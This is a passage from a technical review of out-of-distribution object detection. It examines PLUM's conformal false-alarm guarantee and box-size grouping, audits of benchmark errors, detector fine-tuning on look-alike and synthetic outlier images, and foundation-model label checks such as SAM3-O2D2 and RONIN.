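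PLUM requires access to training images, and Lee and colleagues used 16,551 from PASCAL-VOC and 10,000 from BDD100K. It doesn't require outliers, another model or a second pass through the detector.

### The false-alarm guarantee

If a known test box and the reference boxes of its group are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of their scores is equally likely, PLUM flags the test box at level $\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$. With 99 reference boxes, for example, a known box is equally likely to take any of 100 ranks, and a 5% test flags it if it takes one of the lowest five. This bound holds for any score distribution, even if the score doesn't separate known from unknown objects, so it doesn't measure how many unknown objects the test finds.

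The formula for $u$ is a conformal p-value, a standard tool for outlier tests. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out that its guarantee holds only on average over possible reference sets. With an unlucky set, the false alarm rate can be too high for all future images. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) considers such guarantees weak for the same reason.

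The risk is largest in small groups. In BDD100K, the group of largest boxes that don't touch the border has only 68 reference boxes. Even with perfect exchangeability, a nominal 5% test has about a 3% chance of a true false-alarm rate above 10% in that group. A 1% test can never flag anything there, because the lowest possible rank is 1/69, or 1.4%. The problem is negligible for the smallest boxes away from the border, which have 44,333 reference boxes. Bates and colleagues also give a stricter version that holds for nearly all reference sets but detects somewhat fewer outliers. PLUM doesn't use it.

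Exchangeability is doubtful because the reference boxes come from images the detector was trained on, and its features may fit those images unusually well. Boxes in the same image also depend on each other. Lee and colleagues acknowledge both problems and prove a second bound, $\alpha+\delta$, that doesn't require exchangeability. The term $\delta$ measures how much more often known test boxes have low scores than the reference boxes do. On the validation images, $\delta$ for the worst group is at most 5.2 percentage points with PLUM, compared with 21 to 49 points, depending on the detector and dataset, with one comparison for all boxes.

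In practice, PLUM's false-alarm rates stay fairly close to the target. At the 5% level with Faster R-CNN, it flags 0.8% to 7.5% of known boxes in PASCAL-VOC and 2.6% to 5.8% in BDD100K, depending on the group. But the validation images come from the same datasets as the training images. If a new camera or heavy snow lowers the scores of ordinary cars, those cars are no longer exchangeable with the reference boxes, and the 5% level no longer applies.

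The guarantee also applies to each box separately, so a scene with many known objects can still have a high chance of at least one false alarm. Bates and colleagues prove that a standard correction for multiple tests limits the average share of false alarms among flagged items, but they assume that the test items are independent, and boxes in the same image are not.

### How much the groups contribute

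Lee and colleagues kept the last backbone stage and changed only the comparison. The values are percentages for Faster R-CNN, averaged over the MS-COCO and OpenImages test sets. The false-alarm columns give the lowest and highest rates among the groups at the 5% level.

| Known boxes used for comparison | VOC AUROC | BDD AUROC | VOC FPR95 | BDD FPR95 | VOC false alarms | BDD false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
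| All | 74.2 | 94.4 | 80.2 | 38.8 | 0.05–20.1 | 0.0–36.6 |
| Same size level | 91.8 | 96.2 | 40.7 | 19.3 | 2.5–6.3 | 3.4–36.2 |
| Same size level and border contact | 91.8 | 95.9 | 41.1 | 22.0 | 0.8–7.4 | 2.6–5.3 |
| Same, with size trend removed (PLUM) | 93.0 | 96.3 | 36.7 | 19.1 | 0.8–7.5 | 2.6–5.8 |

Nearly all the improvement on PASCAL-VOC comes from the size levels. Ranking by size level doesn't change the order of boxes within a level, so the 17.6-point gain in AUROC comes entirely from pairs of boxes in different levels. Border contact adds nothing to AUROC and raises FPR95 on BDD100K, but it evens out the false alarms between groups on that dataset, where one group would otherwise have a rate of 36%.

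PLUM's treatment of border contact lowers the AUROC more with Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector. On BDD100K, the AUROC falls from 95.8% with one comparison for all boxes to 94.4% with PLUM. Only 2.7% of the known boxes there touch the border, compared with about a third of the unknown ones, so flagging every box at the border would give an AUROC of about 65% without any information about the object. The single comparison benefits from this accidental difference in the test images, and PLUM does not. Its lower AUROC is probably closer to what the score would achieve on a road, where there is no particular reason for unknown objects to be at the edge of the image.

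### Which layer to use

The usual Mahalanobis score for detectors uses the features just before the logits. Lee and colleagues argue that these features come too late in the network. A detector is trained to separate its known classes, so the layers built for that purpose may discard whatever distinguishes a zebra from a horse. They call the start of these layers the task boundary. In Faster R-CNN, it lies between the backbone and the feature pyramid, which combines backbone features at several resolutions. The table shows the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance at different layers, averaged over both OOD sets.

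| Features | VOC, one comparison | VOC, PLUM groups | BDD, one comparison | BDD, PLUM groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone, stage 2 | 72.5 | 86.8 | 53.5 | 89.6 |
| Backbone, stage 3 | 66.9 | 88.4 | 51.8 | 92.3 |
| Backbone, stage 4 | 63.5 | 89.7 | 78.2 | 94.9 |
| Backbone, stage 5 (last) | 74.2 | 93.0 | 94.4 | 96.3 |
| Feature pyramid | 53.9 | 82.3 | not reported | not reported |
| First fully connected layer | 54.7 | 60.2 | 84.4 | 88.2 |
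| Second fully connected layer | 58.5 | 65.0 | 87.8 | 86.6 |
| Logits | 78.0 | 76.9 | 86.8 | 84.1 |

When PLUM groups boxes by size, AUROC rises through the backbone and falls in the layers after it. On PASCAL-VOC the drop is steep, and grouping recovers little of what the later layers lose. Without grouping, the logits would look better than the last backbone stage, so a study that ignored box size could have picked the wrong layer. Moving from the second fully connected layer to the last backbone stage adds 15.7 points and grouping alone adds 6.5, but doing both adds 34.5, more than the two separate gains combined.

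Deformable DETR shows the same pattern. On PASCAL-VOC, its backbone has an AUROC of 92.9% and its decoder 48.8%, no better than chance.

The later layers may still contain information about unknown objects. Lee and colleagues note that a trained classifier could find differences that a plain distance dilutes. The best layer may also depend on the method. When Wilson and colleagues trained SAFE's network on single backbone layers, most layers did poorly, except for the four they had chosen and a cluster of others.

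### Benchmark results

The table compares PLUM with scores that Lee and colleagues ran themselves, all on Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95, in percent.

| Method | VOC / COCO | VOC / OpenImages | BDD / COCO | BDD / OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, later features | 58.0 / 96.9 | 55.4 / 97.6 | 88.1 / 57.0 | 87.1 / 59.5 |
| Nearest neighbour | 84.7 / 60.3 | 82.0 / 60.8 | 90.1 / 42.5 | 90.8 / 39.4 |
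| VOS | 89.6 / 46.4 | 85.7 / 54.4 | 86.5 / 45.9 | 88.7 / 37.0 |
| SAFE | 78.6 / 51.1 | 90.7 / 24.0 | 92.0 / 23.9 | 95.3 / 14.0 |
| PLUM | 91.5 / 44.2 | 94.5 / 29.3 | 95.1 / 24.4 | 97.5 / 13.9 |

PLUM has the highest AUROC in every pairing, by 1.9 to 3.8 points over the next-best method in the full comparison. Its lead is less consistent on FPR95, where SAFE is clearly better on PASCAL-VOC with OpenImages and the two are practically tied on BDD100K. PLUM's improvement over the ordinary Mahalanobis score is surprising because both use nearly the same distance formula.

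On PASCAL-VOC with MS-COCO, PLUM accepts 44.2% of unknown boxes as known (its FPR95). It catches about 679 of the 1,216 unknown boxes, compared with 518 for energy, and each method wrongly rejects 858 known boxes.

With Deformable DETR, PLUM leads in three pairings. SAFE wins the fourth, PASCAL-VOC with OpenImages, with an FPR95 of 7.3% compared with 25.6%.

### Small boxes and a zebra

PLUM ranks each box within its group, so its AUROC can be measured separately for each group. On PASCAL-VOC with MS-COCO, the AUROC for boxes away from the border is 84.8% at the smallest size level, 90.8% and 94.2% at the next two, and 92.9% at the largest. It is usually lower for boxes at the border than for others of the same size (88.6% instead of 94.2% at the third level), possibly because part of the object lies outside the picture.

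Small boxes contain few pixels and the last backbone stage is coarse, so the features of these boxes may include a lot of their surroundings. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the smallest boxes in BDD100K reach 95.9% with the same OOD set. Grouping boxes by size corrects unfair comparisons between sizes, but it can't add information missing from a small box.

Other methods have more trouble with small objects. *SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) tested RONIN, which uses an image generator to repaint each object as its predicted class and compares the result with the original. On PASCAL-VOC with MS-COCO, RONIN's AUROC was 94.7% on large objects and 51.1% on small ones. The paper's own method, which relies on SAM3, had a smaller drop in AUROC, from 98.3% to 90.8%. These figures come from a subset of the benchmark and use different size categories, so they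 aren't directly comparable with PLUM's.

PLUM also fails on at least one zebra that looks like a horse, accepting the detector's horse label, although it flags some other zebras that a single threshold accepts. Lee and colleagues show these as illustrations and don't report how often each outcome occurs. The method could explain the failure. If a zebra's backbone features lie close to the horse mean, comparing its box with others of the same size won't help. PLUM's groups also mix all known classes, so a zebra that is unusual for a horse may still score within the range of, say, sofas and trains in boxes of the same size.

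### Objects or datasets?

Lee and colleagues also tested PLUM with the background-box check that SAFE had failed. PLUM's AUROC on background boxes stays within 6 points of the ideal 50% in three pairings, but it reaches 73.5% on PASCAL-VOC with OpenImages. Part of PLUM's 94.5% in that pairing therefore probably comes from differences between the two photo collections.

The layer results support the same conclusion. In that pairing, the distance on backbone stage 2, whose features mostly describe local patterns such as edges and textures, has an AUROC of 93.3% with PLUM's groups, only 1.2 points below the last stage. With MS-COCO, the difference between these two stages is 11 points. If local patterns are almost enough to separate known from unknown boxes, the test requires little object recognition.

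The background test doesn't fully isolate the background. A box that overlaps no detection may still contain an unknown object that the detector missed, and features near an object can include information about it. But these effects would also raise the result with MS-COCO, where PLUM is only 5 points from 50%.

When the second check took the known objects from MS-COCO as well, PLUM's AUROC changed by only 0.6 points. This is good evidence for the MS-COCO result, but it doesn't cover OpenImages, where the background boxes revealed the problem. The most trustworthy comparison on PASCAL-VOC is therefore the one with MS-COCO, where PLUM leads VOS by 1.9 points of AUROC and 2.2 points of FPR95.

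All these results use the original benchmark images, without the corrections by Montoya and colleagues. Some of the OOD images contain known objects, and Lee and colleagues show ID images in which PLUM flags a real unknown object, which the benchmark counts as a false alarm. Correcting the images could improve or worsen the results. Like every score for detected boxes, PLUM cannot flag unknown objects that the detector gives no box. Images without any boxes are most common in BDD100K with OpenImages, the pairing where PLUM scores best.

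Lee and colleagues, who developed PLUM, produced these results themselves, and their reruns of rival scores differ somewhat from earlier results. For the nearest-neighbour score, Wilson and colleagues reported AUROCs of 85.1% on PASCAL-VOC with OpenImages and 87.5% on BDD100K with MS-COCO, while Lee and colleagues obtained 82.0% and 90.1%. These differences are about as large as PLUM's lead over the next-best method but much smaller than the effect of box size on PASCAL-VOC, which is the better-supported finding. Lee and colleagues say they used no OOD data to set any part of PLUM, but they tested the choice of layer on the same OOD images as the final method. A rerun by another group on the corrected images, with near and far objects reported separately, would show whether the lead holds and how often zebras are mistaken for horses.

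## Detectors helped by outlier images or foundation models

PLUM, VOS and SAFE rely on the detector's own training images. Other methods use either images of objects that stand in for unknown ones or a foundation model, a large network trained on very broad data. These methods can remove most of the wrong labels on unknown objects, but some do so by making the detector ignore the objects. For AUROC and FPR95, ID is again the positive class.

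### A second audit of the benchmark

Like Montoya and colleagues, Wu, He and colleagues (2025) found known objects among the OOD images of the standard benchmark. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, they searched the benchmark's OpenImages part with a detector that recognises more than 500 classes and found 220 known objects in 104 of 1,852 images. That is only 6% of the images, but the known objects account for 12.75% of the boxes from a PASCAL-VOC detector and 13.77% of those from a BDD100K detector. This is probably because detectors find objects of their own classes far more often than unknown ones.

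These boxes inflate the reported FPR95. Let $m$ be the share of such boxes and $F$ the true FPR95. If the score accepts 95% of them, as it does for other known objects, the reported value is

$$F_{\text{reported}}=(1-m)\,F+0.95\,m$$

The error is therefore $m(0.95-F)$, which is largest for the best methods. With $m$ at 12.75%, the measured FPR95 is 4.5 percentage points too high for a method whose true FPR95 is 60%, and 10.8 points too high for one whose true FPR95 is 10%.

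Wu and colleagues measured an increase of 9.85 points on PASCAL-VOC and 5.58 on BDD100K. The formula gives the PASCAL-VOC increase only if the true FPR95 is about 18%, which is lower than most methods reach on this pairing. Part of the increase may come from other boxes in the images they removed.

They also found unlabelled unknown objects in the ID test images. PASCAL-VOC has an estimated 746 of them alongside 12,648 known objects, or 5.6% of the total. A threshold that accepts 95% of supposedly known boxes can reject only 5%, so if the detector put a box on every one of these objects, even a score that separated known from unknown perfectly would accept some unknown objects. The counts are rough because they come from a model.

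Wu and colleagues also suggest reporting results without atypical known objects, such as birds with rare shapes or colours. This lowers the FPR95 of the nearest-neighbour score on PASCAL-VOC with OpenImages from 53.8% to 44.7%. The case for this change is weaker, because atypical objects still belong to the known classes. Wu and colleagues also use distances between features to choose which objects to remove, so a score based on such distances is bound to improve.

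For their own experiments, they built two test sets of 1,000 OpenImages photographs each. The near set shows objects that resemble known classes, and the far set shows other objects or no recognisable object. They removed images in which YOLOE, a detector that searches for objects by name, found a known class.

### Training on look-alikes

He, Wu and colleagues (2025) change the detector itself so that it produces fewer boxes on unknown objects. *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models* first presented the method for YOLO detectors, and the journal version extends it to Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR.

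A language model first suggests categories that resemble the known classes without belonging to them. Cats and dogs, for example, can share the same look-alikes. Wu and colleagues then take about 2,000 images of these categories from Caltech 256, a collection of object photographs, and fine-tune the detector on them together with its original training data. Every object in the look-alike images counts as background:

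$$L=L_{\text{known}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{look-alike}}$$

If the detector gives a look-alike animal a probability of 0.8 for "horse" during training, the binary cross-entropy loss is −log(1 − 0.8) = 1.61, compared with 0.11 for a probability of 0.1. Training pushes the probability down until the box falls below the confidence threshold. This is a form of outlier exposure, as in the work on pixels, but it trains the detector to discard outliers instead of flagging them.

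The test categories differ from the look-alikes used in training. The table shows how many boxes remain on the near and far sets combined, with and without a nearest-neighbour filter that rejects boxes with unfamiliar features.

| Detector | Known classes | Original | Original with filter | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with filter | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | BDD100K | 1,367 | 734 | 218 | 127 | 91% |
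| YOLOv10 | PASCAL-VOC | 1,386 | 617 | 457 | 194 | 86% |
| Faster R-CNN | BDD100K | 4,210 | 2,115 | 636 | 374 | 91% |
| Faster R-CNN | PASCAL-VOC | 3,485 | 1,833 | 1,797 | 963 | 72% |
| RT-DETR | BDD100K | 4,365 | 2,660 | 1,393 | 765 | 82% |
| RT-DETR | PASCAL-VOC | 3,900 | 2,644 | 1,930 | 856 | 78% |

Wu and colleagues' main result is the 91% reduction for YOLOv10 on BDD100K, which requires both fine-tuning and the filter and covers only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.25. Fine-tuning alone gives an 84% reduction.

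Fine-tuning lowers the YOLO detector's average precision on the known BDD100K classes from 26.3% to 25.6%. Accuracy on small objects was already below 3% and hardly changes. These figures don't include the filter, whose usual threshold rejects another 5% of known boxes.

The drawback is easier to see with Faster R-CNN, which Wu and colleagues also changed to discard any box whose most probable class is "background". On BDD100K, this rule alone lowers average precision by only 1.2 percentage points, but recall of known objects falls from 71.6% to 63.9%. Precision rises from 61.3% to 76.2% because the rule also removes many wrong boxes.

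The choice of look-alikes matters somewhat, but most of the benefit remains without the closest ones. In a separate test with YOLOv10 on BDD100K, Wu and colleagues ranked the candidate categories by how similar CLIP's representations of their names were to those of the known classes. Training on the three most similar categories per class removed 85% of the false boxes, and training on the three least similar removed 75%. Average precision was 24.6% with the most similar categories and 25.2% with the least similar.

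A developer who already knows about a particular failure can train the detector on examples of it. Detectors trained on BDD100K often label horses as pedestrians. Fine-tuning on 100 horse images reduced these errors on the remaining 900 or so images from more than 1,000 to about 300. Horses are then part of the training data, so this method repairs known failures rather than preparing the detector for new objects.

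### From a wrong label to no box

The table counts boxes on OOD images, so a detector that never produced a box would have a perfect score. Fine-tuning is designed to reduce this count by teaching the detector to treat unknown objects as background, so it ignores objects it would otherwise have misclassified.

The YOLOv10 counts on BDD100K give an idea of the scale, assuming that each of the 1,367 original boxes lies on a different unknown object and that fine-tuning only removes boxes.

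| Outcome | Original with filter | Fine-tuned with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as a known class | 734 | 127 |
| Flagged as unknown | 633 | 91 |
| No box | 0 | 1,149 |

Among these objects, the share with a wrong label falls from 54% to 9%, but the share flagged as unknown also falls, from 46% to 7%. The original detector with the filter would have flagged 633 objects, and the fine-tuned one flags 91.

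Some of the original boxes didn't lie on an object, so removing them is correct. Wu and colleagues show false "bird" detections that depend on leaves and grass in the background, and the far set includes scenes without recognisable objects. Because the evaluation doesn't match boxes to objects, it can't distinguish these correct removals from cases where the detector now ignores a real object.

Whether suppression helps also depends on how the system uses the boxes. A system that counts pedestrians works better if it stops counting horses. But a car that mistakes a horse for a pedestrian would probably still brake, while a car whose detector ignores the horse has no detection to trigger braking. For driving, I would want to see unknown recall before and after fine-tuning, as well as the number of wrong labels.

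### Painting unknown objects into street scenes

Outlier images can also teach a detector to find unknown objects. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) introduce SynOE-OD in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*. They give the detector one extra class for everything unknown and train it to draw boxes for that class like any other.

ChatGPT supplied a list of 90 things that are unusual on a street, such as penguins, sofas and crates. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then painted them into photographs from the driving dataset nuImages, in place of a known object or on an empty stretch of road. The resulting training data contain 15,604 outliers and 82,197 known objects.

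The generator doesn't always follow the prompt. When prompted to replace a car with a penguin, it may paint another car, and training on that image would teach the detector that cars are unknown. Grounding DINO therefore checks each result. If it finds the penguin, it supplies an accurate box. If it finds a car, the procedure restores the original image, and if it finds nothing, the procedure discards the box. Replacing the original, loose boxes with accurate ones raises average precision for unknown objects on RoadObstacle21 from 1.3% to 46.9%.

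Ilyas and colleagues compared their detector with VOS and with an ID-only detector, which was trained only on known objects. All three used the same nuImages data. Since the ID-only detector has no class for unknown objects, the evaluation treats all its boxes as unknown. The table gives the percentage of unknown objects found and the number of false alarms.

| Detector | RoadObstacle21 found | False alarms | RoadAnomaly21 found | False alarms | LostAndFound found | False alarms |
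|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID-only | 25% | 144 | 61% | 6,772 | 29% | 3,932 |
| VOS | 3% | 17 | 40% | 2,359 | 17% | 921 |
| SynOE-OD | 85% | 471 | 57% | 1,222 | 65% | 2,565 |

On RoadObstacle21, SynOE-OD finds 474 of 557 objects, while VOS finds 16. VOS's virtual outliers change how the detector classifies boxes, but don't teach it to propose boxes for these objects. On RoadAnomaly21, the ID-only detector finds slightly more objects than SynOE-OD, but with more than five times as many false alarms. SynOE-OD also has many false alarms, which make up about half of its boxes on RoadObstacle21 and about two thirds on LostAndFound.

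Average precision on known classes drops from 42.2% to 40.6%. By class, the drop is about one percentage point for cars and 3.5 for bicycles, mainly because the procedure paints over some objects of classes that are already rare. Using only a quarter of the outliers preserves most of the benefit and nearly all the accuracy on known classes.

Ilyas and colleagues left 2,741 of the painted objects unlabeled, so the detector learned to treat them as background. Average precision on RoadAnomaly21 fell from 26.0% to 20.0% with one detector and from 29.3% to 20.1% with another. This result is directly relevant to the suppression method, because the look-alike images of Wu and colleagues deliberately give a detector the same kind of signal.

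Of the 90 outlier categories, 20 also occur in the test sets. Removing them lowered average precision by at most 1.5 points with DINO-DETR, a transformer-based detector. With Grounding DINO, the result on LostAndFound fell from 29.2% to 25.6%, but removing 20 unrelated categories lowered it just as much. So the detector doesn't depend on having the test categories among its painted outliers. Its earlier training may still have included them, because the detectors started from weights trained on COCO or larger collections.

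Realistic outlier images don't guarantee a good result. *Dream-Box* (Isaac-Medina and Breckon, 2025) uses Stable Diffusion to replace known objects with distorted versions, such as a transparent or melting bus. On PASCAL-VOC with MS-COCO, its better variant has an AUROC of 80.4% and an FPR95 of 59.4%, both worse than the ordinary energy score's. *Dream-Box* also trains the candidate stage to treat the distorted objects as objects, which could reduce the number of unknown objects the detector ignores, but AUROC and FPR95 wouldn't show this.

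### An elephant labelled as a cow

SAM3-O2D2, a method by Görnhardt and colleagues, leaves the detector unchanged and checks its labels with SAM3. The image version of SAM3 takes an object's name as a prompt and returns a box and a confidence for each match.

Suppose a detector trained on PASCAL-VOC, which has no elephant class, processes an image of a car and an elephant and labels the elephant "cow". SAM3-O2D2 then runs SAM3 once with the prompt "car" and once with "cow". The first run returns a box around the car, which confirms the detector's label. The second returns nothing at the elephant's position, so the method flags the "cow" as unknown.

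More precisely, let $b$ be a box from the detector, and let $b_j$ and $u_j$ be the boxes and confidences that SAM3 returns for the same class. The score is the highest confidence among the boxes that overlap $b$ sufficiently:

$$S(b)=\max_{j:\ \mathrm{IoU}(b,b_j)\ge 0.2}u_j$$

If no box overlaps enough, the score is 0. Suppose SAM3 returns a car box with a confidence of 0.93 and an IoU of 0.85, but no box that overlaps the elephant enough. The car then scores 0.93 and the elephant 0. If a real cow stands beside the elephant, SAM3 might return a box for the cow with a confidence of 0.90 but an IoU of only 0.05 with the elephant's box, so the elephant still scores 0. Without the overlap condition, the elephant would score 0.90 and be accepted as a cow.

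On the standard benchmark, however, the method works best without this condition. On PASCAL-VOC with MS-COCO, dropping it improves FPR95 from 6.6% to 5.2%. No image in the benchmark contains both known and unknown objects, so checking whether the image contains a cow anywhere is enough. Görnhardt and colleagues keep the condition because real scenes can contain both.

They tested this on the full MS-COCO validation set, where known and unknown objects can appear together. The overlap condition lowers FPR95 from 20.6% to 16.2%, and AUROC is 94.1%. This test is harder and more convincing than the standard one because differences between photo collections can't help separate known from unknown objects.

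### How strong are the results?

The table gives AUROC, then FPR95, in percent. All the methods except VOS use pretrained models that connect images and text. After fine-tuning on a few examples, *RUNA* compares features of the object and of the whole image with the name of the predicted class. RONIN and SAM3-O2D2 need no training on the benchmark's data.

| Method | VOC / COCO | VOC / OpenImages | BDD / COCO | BDD / OpenImages |
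|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | 88.8 / 48.2 | 83.7 / 54.6 | 78.3 / 65.5 | 80.4 / 59.2 |
| RUNA | 92.5 / 30.7 | 93.6 / 26.1 | 93.9 / 16.9 | 96.8 / 10.0 |
| RONIN | 92.3 / 25.4 | 93.1 / 18.9 | 92.9 / 26.0 | 91.9 / 23.3 |
| SAM3-O2D2 | 97.52 / 6.56 | 94.6 / 16.5 | 98.5 / 4.6 | 98.4 / 5.0 |

SAM3-O2D2 has the best results in every pairing here except the two with OpenImages, where UNI-OOD, another method with some fine-tuning, is slightly better. The SAM3-O2D2 results come from only the first 400 images each of PASCAL-VOC, MS-COCO and OpenImages and the first 200 of BDD100K. The reported rates for PASCAL-VOC with MS-COCO are consistent with 442 unknown boxes, of which the method accepted 29.

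Using small subsets doesn't seem to inflate SAM3-O2D2's scores. On the full BDD100K test sets, its AUROC is 98.0% with MS-COCO and 98.5% with OpenImages, while RONIN's falls to 78.4% and 83.9%. The small subsets therefore understate the gap between the two methods.

SAM3-O2D2 still does worse on smaller objects. On PASCAL-VOC with MS-COCO, its FPR95 is 3.7% for large objects, 14.5% for medium ones and 21.7% for small ones. The figure for small objects is consistent with 5 accepted boxes out of only 23, so it is very uncertain. FPR95 is also somewhat higher in dark parts of images (10.8%) than in brighter ones (6.5%).

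Many of the method's errors come from the detector. At the threshold that accepts 95% of boxes on ID images, nearly all the rejected boxes are detector mistakes, such as a wrong class or a box containing no object. Only 0.27% of the boxes cover a real known object that SAM3 failed to confirm. In one such case, SAM3 didn't match an armchair to the label "chair".

Some errors on OOD images come from the benchmark, as the audit by Wu and colleagues would suggest. In one OpenImages photograph, SAM3 correctly confirmed a bottle, but the benchmark counts this as an error because the image is supposed to contain no known objects. SAM3 also made a real error by confirming a pineapple as a "potted plant".

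### RONIN repaints the object

RONIN checks a detector's labels with a diffusion model, which repaints each detected object as its predicted class. The repainted object should resemble the original if the label is right, but look quite different if, for example, the detector has labeled an elephant "cow". *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Objects through Class-Conditioned Inpainting*, which introduced RONIN, argues that a generator can reveal a detector's mistakes because the two are trained on different objectives.

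CLIP measures three similarities: between the original object and the class name, between the painted object and the class name, and between the two objects. RONIN combines them into one score. But two cows can differ in colour, pose and lighting, which also affects the comparison. SAM3-O2D2 avoids this problem by comparing only positions and class names.

Inaccurate boxes affect RONIN more than SAM3-O2D2. Görnhardt and colleagues moved the corners of each box at random by up to a quarter of its width and height. SAM3-O2D2's FPR95 stayed at 6.6%, while RONIN's rose from 27.8% to 34.6%.

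SAM3-O2D2 is also faster than RONIN, taking about 0.1 seconds per image on an A100 data-centre graphics processor, compared with 0.48 seconds for RONIN's fastest version. Neither figure includes the detector's running time. SAM3 processes the image once, which takes 63 milliseconds, and then needs 36 milliseconds for one class name or 53 for three. RONIN's computation grows in proportion to the number of predicted classes, from 32 trillion operations for one class to 97 trillion for three, while SAM3-O2D2 needs between 4 and 5 trillion.

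A car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres in 0.1 seconds. That delay may be acceptable, but a car's computer is likely to be slower than an A100.

### No box, no prompt

SAM3-O2D2 gets its prompts from the detector. If the detector misses an OOD object, there is no label to check and SAM3 doesn't run. The detector predicted nothing in 37% to 76% of OOD images, depending on its training data and the source of the images. Görnhardt and colleagues mention this as an advantage for speed, but it also means that those images don't count toward AUROC or FPR95.

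Suppose every OOD image contains one unknown object and the detector produces no box in 60% of the images. Even if the detector draws a box around the unknown object in each remaining image, flagging 93.4% of those boxes finds only 37% of the unknown objects.

A foundation model could search for unknown objects directly, without the detector running first. Ilyas and colleagues include such a baseline, in which Grounding DINO searches street scenes using text prompts. Its average precision on RoadObstacle21 is 48.5%, compared with up to 57.6% for SynOE-OD. Choosing the prompts is difficult because nobody can list every object that might appear on a road.

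### Unknown to the detector, but not to SAM3

Like CLIP in the pixel methods, SAM3 and Stable Diffusion were probably trained on images of most of the objects that count as unknown in these tests. "Zero-shot" means only that a method needs no training on the benchmark's data. The results therefore measure how much a broader model can help a narrow detector. They can't be compared directly with results from PLUM or other ID-only methods as evidence of what a detector can learn from known classes alone.

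A model usually learns to tell cows from other animals partly from pictures of those other animals. But SAM3 only has to recognise cows, not elephants, so it could reject an animal it had never seen if it recognised cows precisely enough. The benchmark can't measure how much of SAM3's success depends on pictures of other animals, because it contains few objects that would be new to SAM3. Testing this would require objects missing from SAM3's training data as well as the detector's, such as a newly designed vehicle that the detector labels "car".
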